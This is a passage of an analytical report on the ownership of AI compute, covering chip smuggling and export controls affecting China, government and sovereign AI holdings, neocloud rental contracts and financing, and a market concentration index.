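The world total already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded them as sales to buyers outside China, so adding them to the Chinese total means subtracting them from another owner's. Epoch assumes that none came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, which is plausible because a company like Microsoft has little reason to supply smugglers. The chips should therefore be subtracted from the unnamed owners' 3.2 million H100e.

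| Smuggled compute | Chinese total | China's share of the world | Left for unnamed owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 1.1 million | 5.5% | 3.2 million |
| 0.29 million (low) | 1.4 million | 7% | 2.9 million |
| 0.66 million (median) | 1.8 million | 9% | 2.5 million |
| 1.6 million (high) | 2.7 million | 13.5% | 1.6 million |

The share held outside Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon is about 34% in every row. With the median estimate, Chinese companies together held more computing power than either Oracle or CoreWeave, and over a third of the Chinese total was smuggled. With the high estimate, most of the Chinese total was smuggled.

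The high estimate is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's other sales. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to "sovereign AI", which would be around 1.3 million H100e, mostly belonging to unnamed owners. If smugglers had also taken 1.6 million, only about 0.3 million would remain for all the world's other small clouds, businesses and laboratories. The two categories could overlap, though, because Nvidia lists Singapore among the main countries for its sovereign AI sales, and some chips sold there may have ended up in China.

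### Licensed sales start and stop

The US allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider exports of the much faster H200 case by case. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it was still valuable. According to the think tank IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters were running mainly on Hopper chips, the H200's generation, in December 2025.

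The US attached conditions to chip exports to China. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a chip couldn't exceed half the amount shipped to US customers. Buyers had to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the chips had to pass through the US so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China was refusing most deliveries, which limited sales more than American reluctance did. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University,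 told Technopolis News that Beijing preferred to build demand for its own chip industry (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

In August China let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips. Each company had US licences for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) notes that Hong Kong, where those chips were to stay, doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

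Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, about 2% of its data center revenue. At $28,000 a chip, that would be roughly 85,000 H200s, or 85,000 H100e. These chips would add about a fifth to the Nvidia compute that Chinese companies had bought officially since 2022. But they would raise Chinese companies' share of the world's compute by less than half a percentage point, even measured against the world's stock at the end of 2025, which was smaller than in October 2026.

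Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data center computing hardware in China, according to secwatch.observer. Unless that changes, growth in the computing power Chinese companies own will have to come from Chinese chipmakers and smugglers.

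### Renting abroad

For years US rules limited which chips Chinese companies could buy but mostly let them rent the same chips in other countries. The limits also applied to purchases for foreign subsidiaries, because the licence requirement follows a company's headquarters, as the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026. Chinese companies therefore had a reason to rent chips from foreign clouds, so the ownership figures understate their access to computing power.

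Megaspeed, for example, had about 86,000 chips that Nvidia could find, in addition to the missing ones. ABC News reports that it uses chips in Southeast Asian data centers to provide computing power to Chinese companies. In a count by owner, such chips belong to Megaspeed, a Singapore company.

There is no good estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent, but a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies gives some idea. Jefferies expects new US restrictions to reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. At $50,000 per Blackwell, including the rest of the rack, that would buy two to three million H100e. Nvidia expects other buyers to make up for the lost sales, some of which would have been to non-Chinese customers in the affected countries. But even if only half of the amount reflects Chinese demand, foreign clouds would have bought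 as much compute for Chinese customers in one year as Chinese companies had officially bought by the end of 2025.

The restrictions took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The rule defines "significant" using a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which is tiny compared with the clusters that train leading models. The threshold applies to linked data centers as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a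 customer's work over several connected sites.

Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that selects which videos or products to show people. The exemption could matter a good deal to ByteDance, depending on how broadly officials interpret it.

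The rule changes who can use the chips already in Malaysia or Singapore, but not who owns them. It may have more effect on who buys new chips there. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, but Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. Microsoft or Oracle can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a local cloud company.

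## How much governments and national clouds hold

Governments and public research bodies probably owned between 1% and 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or very roughly 300,000 to 600,000 H100e. Government-supported companies own more, though nobody has counted all their chips. Announcements overstate how much compute both groups have, because most of the promised chips aren't running yet.

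### Counting machines one by one

Chip sales data don't separate public buyers from private ones, so the best evidence on public ownership is a list of individual machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. An AI supercomputer here is a system of AI chips on one campus that, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading machine. By March 2025 a new machine needed about 2,000 H100e to qualify.

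To find the machines, the researchers ran Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering 12 days at a time, plus separate searches for each country and year. A language model extracted names and chip counts from over 20,000 websites, which produced about 2,500 possible machines. They checked these by hand and added others from company announcements and the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for machines in China. After removing planned machines, likely duplicates and doubtful cases, and adding some machines from before 2019, the researchers had 470 machines for the ownership figures.

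Owners seldom publish the day a machine starts running, so Pilz and colleagues usually use the date of the first report that it exists, which they expect to be a few weeks to a few months late. The delay makes fast-growing owners look smaller than they are. If a company's compute grows 2.7-fold a year and its machines enter the list two months late, its listed total is about 15% too low.

The bigger limitation is that the list includes only 10–20% of the computing power of all such machines. It has 43% of Meta's H100s, none of Apple's and under 4% of Google's TPUs. With so much missing, one machine can shift the results. xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, makes up about a fifth of the list's computing power.

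### The public share is smaller than the list suggests

Companies' share of the listed computing power rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest is in machines with both public and private owners, or in private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government.

The largest company machines grew 2.7-fold a year over this period and the largest public ones 1.9-fold, so the gap between them doubled about every two years. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. El Capitan cost about $600 million and Colossus about $7 billion.

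The 15% figure is almost certainly too high. Governments usually publish the size of their machines, while companies often keep quiet about theirs, so the list probably includes a much larger part of the public machines than of the private ones. A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

true public share = listed public share × (coverage of all machines / coverage of public machines)

Suppose the list covers 15% of all compute. If it also covers 15% of public compute, then the public share of all compute is 15%, the same as on the list. If it covers half of public compute, the true share is 4.5%, and if it covers all public compute, the true share is just over 2%.

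The list probably covered well over half of public machines outside China, since it included 43% of the H100s of even a private company like Meta. It probably missed more of the secret government machines and Chinese state-backed centers, because their owners have reasons to hide them. A true public share of 2–5% in early 2025 seems reasonable.

The absolute numbers for the listed machines give a similar result. Together, these machines had just over 1 million H100e, so the public ones had about 150,000. The listed public machines alone were therefore about 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2024, which was between 6 and 7 million H100e.

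The public share has probably fallen since then. The world's compute roughly tripled in 2025. If public compute grew 1.9-fold, the rate at which the largest public machines had been growing, its share fell by more than a third. The estimate of 1–3% for the end of the year assumes this growth. That would be 4–9% of the compute held outside Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

The same bias affects the 2019 figure, since the big technology companies already had many unlisted chips. Public bodies may never have owned 60% of the world's AI compute, but they used to own the largest known machines.

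### Which countries have the machines

In March 2025, about 75% of the listed performance was in the United States and 15% in China. Britain, Germany and Japan, which all used to be important in supercomputing, had very little. The American share is close to the 72% of recently sold AI compute that was in the United States according to the customs records.

China's 15% share looks high compared with the 5% of world compute that Chinese companies had officially bought by the end of 2025. This is partly because Pilz and colleagues calculated the 15% from 16-bit speeds, and many chips in China do relatively badly at 8-bit arithmetic. Measured in H100e, the listed Chinese machines had 110,000, or about a tenth of the total. The figures also count machines by location, not by owner. China's listed share was around 40% at the start of 2022, but coverage is so low that this peak may not be real.

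The listed machines in the European Union had about 50,000 H100e, compared with 850,000 in the United States. Pilz and colleagues suggest multiplying each country's figure by five to ten to allow for missing machines. That is probably too much for Europe, because so many of its large machines were public and so easy to find.

### "Sovereign AI" is mostly private property

Sovereign AI made up 15% of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue, which was roughly $29 billion, or 1.3 million H100e. Governments and public laboratories probably owned at most half of that computing power, because most of the chips belong to companies.

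Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in the company's August *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that its sovereign business runs "primarily through the regional neoclouds". Her examples included Yotta and Neysa in India, Firmus in Australia, YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia, Firebird in Armenia and Cassava Technologies in Africa. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main countries for its sovereign business in 2025. That list leaves out Saudi Arabia and South Korea, which have two of the largest announced programs.

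In the quarter ending in April 2026, Nvidia's sovereign sales were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and its AI systems were operating in nearly 40 countries, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Nvidia's total data center revenue nearly doubled over the same period, so the sovereign share stayed about the same or fell slightly. In the next quarter, sovereign sales rose 35% from the previous quarter. They were more than triple their level a year earlier, while data center revenue had slightly more than doubled, so the sovereign share was higher than a year before.

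Nvidia gave no dollar amount for either quarter, but the growth rates allow a rough estimate. If sovereign AI was 15% of sales in the quarter ending April 2025, later growth would bring it to about $14 billion in the quarter ending July 2026. If it was instead 15% in the quarter ending July 2025, the result is about $19 billion. Sovereign AI was therefore probably 16% to 21% of data center revenue by mid-2026. The two calculations would agree if sovereign sales had dropped by about a fifth in mid-2025, which is possible when a few large projects make up much of the total.

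Nvidia also said that its neocloud partners had about 3 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2025 and should have 8 GW at the end of 2026. CoreWeave ran 0.85 GW of that 2025 capacity. If the other 2.15 GW supported as much compute per megawatt as CoreWeave's sites, the other neoclouds had about 2 million H100e, or less if the 3 GW includes power for cooling. The neoclouds' total could therefore include the 1.3 million H100e of sovereign purchases, but those purchases would make up most of the compute owned by neoclouds other than CoreWeave.

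### Who owns, runs and uses the chips

A machine may be called "national" because a government owns it, pays for time on it, or only supports it publicly. The table compares some machines that are already running.

| Machine | Owner | Operator | Main users | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, US | US government | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | nuclear weapons scientists | 44,000 |
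| Frontier, US | US government | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | scientists in many fields | 7,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and European countries | Jülich research centre | European researchers, some companies | 23,500 |
| Isambard-AI, UK | UK public sector | University of Bristol | UK researchers | 5,400 |
| Industrial AI Cloud, Munich | Deutsche Telekom | Deutsche Telekom | paying customers, mainly businesses | 25,000 |

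El Capitan's figure is about 44,000 H100e, or 22% of Colossus's 200,000. Each JUPITER chip counts as one H100e because it contains a Hopper processor. Frontier has about 38,000 chips, and Pilz and colleagues rate it at 14,566 H100e by 16-bit speed. Its rating is half that by 8-bit speed, the measure used for the world total, because H100s run twice as fast in 8-bit and Frontier's AMD chips run no faster.

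The four public machines together have about 80,000 H100e, a tenth of what CoreWeave was running at the end of 2025. CoreWeave has roughly doubled its fleet since then.

Publicly owned machines are not always available for AI research. El Capitan has more compute than the other three public machines combined, but it mainly simulates nuclear weapons, and most of that work is secret. Researchers in fields such as climate science, physics and materials research also use Frontier and JUPITER, so AI researchers get only part of the time on those machines.

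According to Air Street Press, Deutsche Telekom's national cloud in Munich has 10,000 Blackwell chips, which makes it slightly larger than JUPITER in H100 equivalents. The German state is Deutsche Telekom's largest shareholder, but it owns only a minority of the shares, and the cloud is a commercial business. A German ministry would presumably have to pay to train a model there, like any other customer.

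Mistral, a private French company that develops AI models, has more computing power than either machine. It recently switched on a 13,800-chip cluster in France, equivalent to about 35,000 H100s. Mistral is often treated as a national or European champion, though it uses its chips for its own models and customers.

Asian programs also rely on companies. Air Street Press names these running Blackwell clusters in Asia: 4,000 chips at SoftBank in Japan, 4,000 at Naver and about 1,000 at SK Telecom in South Korea, and 1,024 at E2E Networks in India. Governments have encouraged these companies, and India's government subsidises time on chips that private clouds own, so researchers and startups get cheaper computing without the state owning many chips.

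Some capacity that looks national is mainly for foreign customers. Nscale, a British neocloud, has committed 200,000 Blackwell chips to Microsoft. That is about 500,000 H100e, or more than 90 times the capacity of Isambard-AI. Nvidia attributes neoclouds' growth partly to hyperscalers that need extra capacity. Supporting a domestic cloud may therefore not reduce a government's dependence on American companies, because one of them may have reserved most of the chips.

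### Announced and installed chips

By July 2026, owners had installed only about 5% of the Grace-Blackwell chips, such as the GB200, in Air Street Press' index. The index lists 100,128 of these chips as deployed, 308,640 as being installed and 1.66 million as announced, or just under 2.1 million in total.

State-backed plans make up a large part of what isn't running:

| Program | Planned Blackwell chips | Approximate H100e |
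|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | up to 600,000 | 1.5 million |
| South Korea's national program | 260,000 | 650,000 |
| Solstice and Equinox at Argonne National Laboratory, US | 110,000 | 275,000 |

These three programs total 970,000 chips, about half of all those the index lists as announced or being installed. If all were installed, they would equal 2.4 million H100e, about three times what CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025.

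The Saudi figure is the least certain. The "up to" 600,000 chips is a maximum for HUMAIN, an AI company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. All 600,000 would need about 1.35 GW for computing equipment alone, at the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave's newest Blackwells. CoreWeave, which had been building data centers for years, was running 1.7 GW in September 2026. The chips would cost around $30 billion at $50,000 each, including the rest of the rack.

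South Korea's total of 260,000 Nvidia chips combines public and private plans. When Nvidia announced the program in October 2025, about 50,000 of the chips were for government-backed computing and the rest were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. The government's share was also to go into clouds that private companies run. Counting all 260,000 as state compute would overstate the government's share at least fivefold.

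The machines Argonne is building with Nvidia and Oracle would have 275,000 H100e of compute, over six times as much as El Capitan, and might nearly double the total that governments and public laboratories owned at the end of 2025. But the partnership includes investment by companies, so the government may not own or use every chip.

Nvidia gave two more examples on its August call, both hard to count. It announced a partnership with Noetra, which it calls Japan's national AI company, to build a data center for open models. It also said organizations in Europe had unveiled a record 35 new supercomputers with Nvidia chips. "Unveiled" could mean anything from a signed contract to a working machine, and Nvidia didn't give the sizes.

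The 5% figure is probably too low, though, because of how the index treats private sites. It lists about 110,000 chips as being installed at Colossus 2, while Epoch AI estimates that the site was already running twice that number by April 2026. Air Street Press mentions a target of 450,000 chips for Oracle's Abilene site, which had about 200,000 Blackwells in March by Epoch AI's estimate. Counting all of these chips as deployed would raise the share from 5% to as much as 24%.

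That correction raises the estimate for private owners but not for state-backed programs. Air Street Press notes that national machines are easy to count exactly, while private fleets are larger and harder to see. So if a government had switched on 100,000 chips, people would very likely know about it.

Private companies also announce far more than they have built. In September, CoreWeave was running 37% of its contracted power. But CoreWeave reports every quarter how much power it has switched on, which lets investors check its progress. Few governments give such regular updates, so news readers are more likely to remember an announcement of 600,000 chips than to learn how many arrived.

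### What owning the chips secures

A government that owns and runs its machines can decide whose work goes first, keep secret data on its own premises, and use the chips in a crisis without asking a company. No provider can raise the price or give the capacity to a customer who pays more. These are strong reasons for a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency to own hardware.

They also matter more when chips are scarce. Nvidia said in August that its chips were fully used in every cloud it supplies, and it expects supply to limit sales until at least January 2028. Amazon alone is adding 2 million Nvidia chips between mid-2026 and mid-2028. If a government waits to buy chips until it needs a large cluster, customers like Amazon may have already bought the supply.

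But a supplier's government can stop sales of new chips. The United States controls the design of most leading AI chips, and Pilz and colleagues note that it could block deliveries to foreign projects that threatened its lead. Existing machines would keep running, but their owners might struggle to get replacements, repairs and software updates. China is the only country outside the United States whose companies can buy domestically designed AI chips in very large numbers.

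The US export rule that took effect in November 2026 makes new chips harder to get for a Malaysian company such as YTL AI Cloud than for its American rivals. Although the rule is aimed at Chinese customers, it could make Malaysia more dependent on foreign clouds, whatever the Malaysian government wants.

A machine also falls behind quickly, because the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a machine that matches the leader on its first day would have about 1% of the performance of the leading machine five years later. It could still do useful science, but a government that wants to train leading models would have to keep buying new machines, and would depend on its foreign supplier each time.

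Foreign suppliers can also have a financial role. Nvidia now guarantees some neoclouds a minimum revenue from part of their capacity, in exchange for a share of what they earn above that minimum. It says it is a neutral partner to every country and neocloud, but it has a strong interest in persuading each country to build its own data centers. Thirty countries will buy more chips in total if each buys enough for its own busiest day than if they share a few large clouds.

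Who operates a data center matters as much as where it is. If an American company runs one in France, French authorities control the land, permits and power supply, but American law can require the company to hand over data it stores there. A domestic operator that uses American chips avoids that problem but still depends on American hardware. Even if a government owned the company, the building and the chips, it would depend on Nvidia or AMD for the next generation.

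### The case for renting from foreign clouds

Renting is probably the better choice for most government uses of AI. A tax office that uses a model to sort letters needs reliable service at a reasonable price, and it can usually switch providers if something goes wrong. Large clouds also have newer chips, experienced staff and room for sudden increases in demand, while a public machine with 20,000 chips can't provide 50,000 for a month.

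Whether buying chips is cheaper than renting them depends mostly on how busy they are. Colossus's hardware cost about $35,000 per chip, so a public machine with 20,000 similar chips would cost around $700 million, excluding the building, electricity and staff. Renting 20,000 Hoppers around the clock costs about $350 million a year at $2 an hour each, the price Epoch AI assumes for 2025. Buying takes at least two years to pay off if the chips run constantly. If the government needs them only a quarter of the time and can rent by the hour, it takes eight years, and by then the machine is badly out of date.

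A weather service or a weapons laboratory with steady work can save money by buying its machines instead of renting, because rental prices rose in 2026 and national laboratories have sometimes bought at large discounts. Pilz and colleagues cite a press report suggesting that Oak Ridge paid close to half the normal price for Summit's chips.

Cost is a poor guide when losing access to computing power would be dangerous. A foreign cloud provider can suspend a customer the same day its own government orders it to, whereas a machine under domestic control would keep running for months or years. For defence, intelligence and perhaps the most sensitive health records, that time could be worth a high price because it would let a government finish urgent work and look for other suppliers.

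This suggests that governments should own a modest amount of secure computing power and rent the rest. Renting from several clouds would reduce the risk that one company's decision cuts off all the rented computing power. A government could also demand guaranteed computing hours from a national cloud in return for land, electricity or subsidies. Without such a contract, supporting a national cloud helps a domestic company but may give the government no more access than any other customer has.

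Governments also know little about the computing power already on their territory, because companies own most of it and choose what to publish about it. Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report how much they have and how large their biggest machines are. That would cost far less than a new supercomputer, and a government would learn how much it could rent or requisition at home before deciding what to buy.

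## What contracts and financing show about competition

Companies other than Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon own about a third of the world's AI compute, but the share that is independent of the four may be smaller. Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX choose their own customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used them to depend less on their original cloud partners. But Microsoft, Meta and Google also rent from these companies, and many smaller owners rely on borrowed money and help from Nvidia. The contracts are stronger evidence of independence than the financing is.

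### Who rents from whom

OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Meta owns more compute than OpenAI rents, but in late 2025 it signed contracts worth $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, $10 billion with Google and $3 billion with Nebius, plus a reported $20 billion with Oracle. Nearly four fifths of that money will go to companies other than Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

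CoreWeave has to disclose every customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, but it uses letters instead of names. Sean (2026), in *Customer Concentration, Explained*, warns against following a letter from one filing to the next, because CoreWeave may reassign it. Epoch AI thinks the two largest customers in early 2026 were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, their payments developed like this:

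| Quarter of 2026 | CoreWeave's revenue | Microsoft (probable) | OpenAI (probable) | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $2.08 billion | $0.94 billion (45%) | $0.42 billion (20%) | $0.73 billion (35%) |
| April–June | $2.58 billion | $0.93 billion (36%) | $0.67 billion (26%) | $0.98 billion (38%) |
| July–September | $3.66 billion | $0.88 billion (24%) | $1.10 billion (30%) | $1.68 billion (46%) |

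The nine-month totals make it possible to match customers across quarters. CoreWeave reported that one customer provided 33% of its revenue from January to September and another provided 26%. The customer that provided 45% in the first quarter and 36% in the second must have provided 24% in the third to reach 33% for the whole period. If it had provided 30% in the third quarter, its total would be 36%.

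CoreWeave's largest customer, Microsoft, kept paying about $0.9 billion a quarter while the others more than doubled their spending. A year earlier, one customer, probably also Microsoft, had paid about the same amount, which was then 67% of CoreWeave's revenue. CoreWeave now depends much less on one of the four largest owners, but more on OpenAI.

New customers still can't easily rent from CoreWeave. Advance commitments provided 98% of its revenue in the third quarter, and in August its chief executive, Michael Intrator, described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*). Nebius's revenue is also concentrated, with 33% coming from one customer.

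Oracle probably depends even more on a single tenant. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. By March 2026 OpenAI's site at Abilene was nearly half as large as Oracle's whole fleet had been three months earlier.

SpaceX's two big contracts, with Anthropic and Google, are worth about $6.5 billion a quarter at full rate, compared with $7.6 billion of total revenue at its AI division in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's contract alone is worth up to $15 billion a year, more than twice the $6.8 billion Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. If the 110,000 chips in Google's contract are Blackwells, the two customers will use at least 550,000 H100e, around 40% of what SpaceX was running in mid-2026. Google's share is computing power held outside the four companies but rented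 by one of them.

These contracts allow a rough estimate of how much compute was left for other customers at the end of 2025:

1. Owners outside the four held 6.9 million H100e.
2. Chinese companies held about 1.8 million of that, including the median estimate of smuggled chips, which leaves 5.1 million.
3. xAI and Tesla used their 0.7 million themselves, which leaves 4.4 million.
4. OpenAI rented about 0.4 million from Oracle and 0.15 million from CoreWeave, and Microsoft rented 0.35 million from CoreWeave. That leaves roughly 3.5 million, or about 18% of the world total.

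Step 4 estimates shares of CoreWeave's chips from shares of its revenue and interpolates Abilene's size between September and March. The 18% is also an upper limit, because it includes government machines, businesses' private servers and chips that smaller clouds had already rented to Microsoft. So a customer looking for a supplier independent of the four could choose from less than a fifth of the world's compute, and perhaps much less.

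### How much the leading developers use

OpenAI and Anthropic would be a bigger obstacle for other customers if they and their main rivals already took most of the world's supply. At the end of 2025 they probably didn't. Epoch AI estimates the compute that five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers:

| Developer | Median estimate, million H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
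| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world's running compute if chips take three months to install. With a six-month delay the share would be 51%, but the longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, which start from chips bought. Epoch AI concludes that the five together probably used under half of the world's running compute.

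The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable, because OpenAI disclosed that its power capacity had grown from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. Epoch also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and got 1.64 million H100e, almost the same as the estimate based on power. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. That estimate deserves some caution because it comes from a competitor and because Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing, while the memo gave it about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, or the memo's figure may be too high.

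The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are even rougher, because Epoch has to guess how much of each parent company's hardware goes to recommending videos and advertisements. It calls its assumption for Meta "vibe-sy".

More than half of the world's compute was therefore used for other things, such as recommendation systems, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and smaller developers' products. That share may shrink quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and chipmakers may not be able to supply enough chips for it. But OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget, so at least the first year looks plausible.

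Nvidia already depends on this demand. It reported for the year to January 2026 that one "AI research and deployment company", very likely OpenAI, had contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. Some of the cloud companies that appear as separate buyers in Nvidia's accounts are therefore buying to serve the same company.

### A concentration index

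Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all companies' percentage shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A market with one company scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten companies of equal size scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones. Under the US government's merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

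Applying the index to compute requires a figure for each owner. Epoch puts Google at 5.0 million H100e and Meta at 2.3 million, which leaves about 5.8 million of the four companies' total for Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon's own chips and its share of Nvidia's sales suggest that it held about 2.4 million and Microsoft 3.4 million. If half a million H100e in this estimate were assigned to the wrong one of the two, correcting the error would change the index by less than 50 points.

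The right-hand columns count rented chips under the tenant. They are based on the assumption that OpenAI rented 1.2 million H100e from Microsoft, in addition to the chips from Oracle and CoreWeave, and that Anthropic rented 0.7 million from Amazon and 0.5 million from Google. They also count the chips Microsoft rented from CoreWeave under Microsoft. The split between providers is approximate.

| Company | Share by owner | Squared | Share by tenant | Squared |
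|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 625 | 22.5% | 506 |
| Microsoft | 17% | 289 | 12.8% | 163 |
| Amazon | 12% | 144 | 8.5% | 72 |
| Meta | 11.5% | 132 | 11.5% | 132 |
| OpenAI | – | – | 8.8% | 77 |
| Anthropic | – | – | 6% | 36 |
| Oracle | 5.5% | 30 | 3.5% | 12 |
| Chinese companies, as one | 5.5% | 30 | 5.5% | 30 |
| CoreWeave | 4.3% | 18 | 1.8% | 3 |
| xAI | 2.8% | 8 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Tesla | 0.6% | 0 | 0.6% | 0 |
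| Unnamed owners, as 100 equal holders | 16% | 3 | 16% | 3 |
| **Index** | | **1,279** | | **1,042** |

If a single company held everything in the unnamed row, the row would add 256 to the index instead of 3, and the index would be about 1,530 by owner and 1,300 by tenant. The true values are much closer to the figures that use 3, because the row includes dozens of clouds as well as businesses and laboratories. So the index isn't very sensitive to the least certain number in the ownership estimates. Google alone contributes about half of the index.

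Counting chips by tenant instead of owner makes the industry look less concentrated, because it moves compute from three of the largest owners to two developers that own almost none. Whether this is the right way to count depends on how independent the tenants are of the owners. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. If OpenAI were counted as part of Microsoft and Anthropic as part of Amazon, the concentration index by tenant would rise to about 1,370, higher than the index by owner.

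All these versions also treat compute as one market, which makes it look more competitive than it is. A startup that wants to rent chips can't use Meta's, for example. A rough concentration index for rental suppliers alone comes to about 1,700, close to the US threshold for high concentration. It covers Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave, the half of Google's machine learning compute that goes to its cloud business, and perhaps 2 million H100e at smaller clouds. This is probably the most relevant figure for a customer, but also the least certain, because Microsoft and Amazon use an unknown share of their chips themselves.

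The supply of AI chips is far more concentrated than their ownership. Nvidia's chips provide two thirds of the world's AI computing power, and that share alone would score more than 4,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. Outside the four largest owners, Nvidia's share is nearly nine tenths, because few other owners, apart from Huawei's customers in China, have an alternative. A cloud company that doesn't depend on Google or Microsoft can therefore still depend almost entirely on Nvidia.

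### Borrowing against chips and contracts

The four largest owners can pay for chips largely with cash from their other businesses, although capital spending now takes most of the biggest builders' operating profits. Neoclouds have no such businesses, so they borrow against the contracts they sign.

Suppose a large customer agrees to rent a cluster for five years. The neocloud borrows most of the cost of the chips, usually through a subsidiary, and pledges the chips and the contract as security. The customer's rent goes into an account for that deal. The lender is paid first, and the parent company gets what is left. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which examined seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements, reports that the company told investors such loans can cover 70–100% of the cost. Under one of the agreements, the repayment schedule stays the same even if the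 customer's contract weakens.

This kind of loan favours large, creditworthy customers. A bank will lend against a five-year contract with Microsoft, but it has little reason to lend against contracts with 200 startups that each want chips for a month. This helps explain why a few customers rent so much of CoreWeave's capacity.

CoreWeave owed $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026, at an average interest rate of 7.9%. For $41.6 billion of that debt, lenders can make claims on the company itself as well as on particular assets, according to Global Data Center Hub. Interest cost $846 million in the third quarter, more than twice the $379 million of adjusted operating income. CoreWeave expects both to rise in the fourth quarter, with interest still exceeding adjusted operating income.

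Customers have become a second source of money for CoreWeave. In the third quarter, their advance payments increased by $2.1 billion, more than the company's operating cash flow of just under $2 billion. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion more within three months, over $3 billion of it for equipment already running. Some customers also become shareholders, such as the trading firm Jane Street, which invested $1 billion after expanding its business with CoreWeave, according to CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026).

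Prepayments are probably cheaper for CoreWeave than borrowing, but they commit future capacity to customers who can pay early. That makes it harder for CoreWeave to become an open alternative for smaller customers, even as it grows.

### Nvidia's support and its conditions

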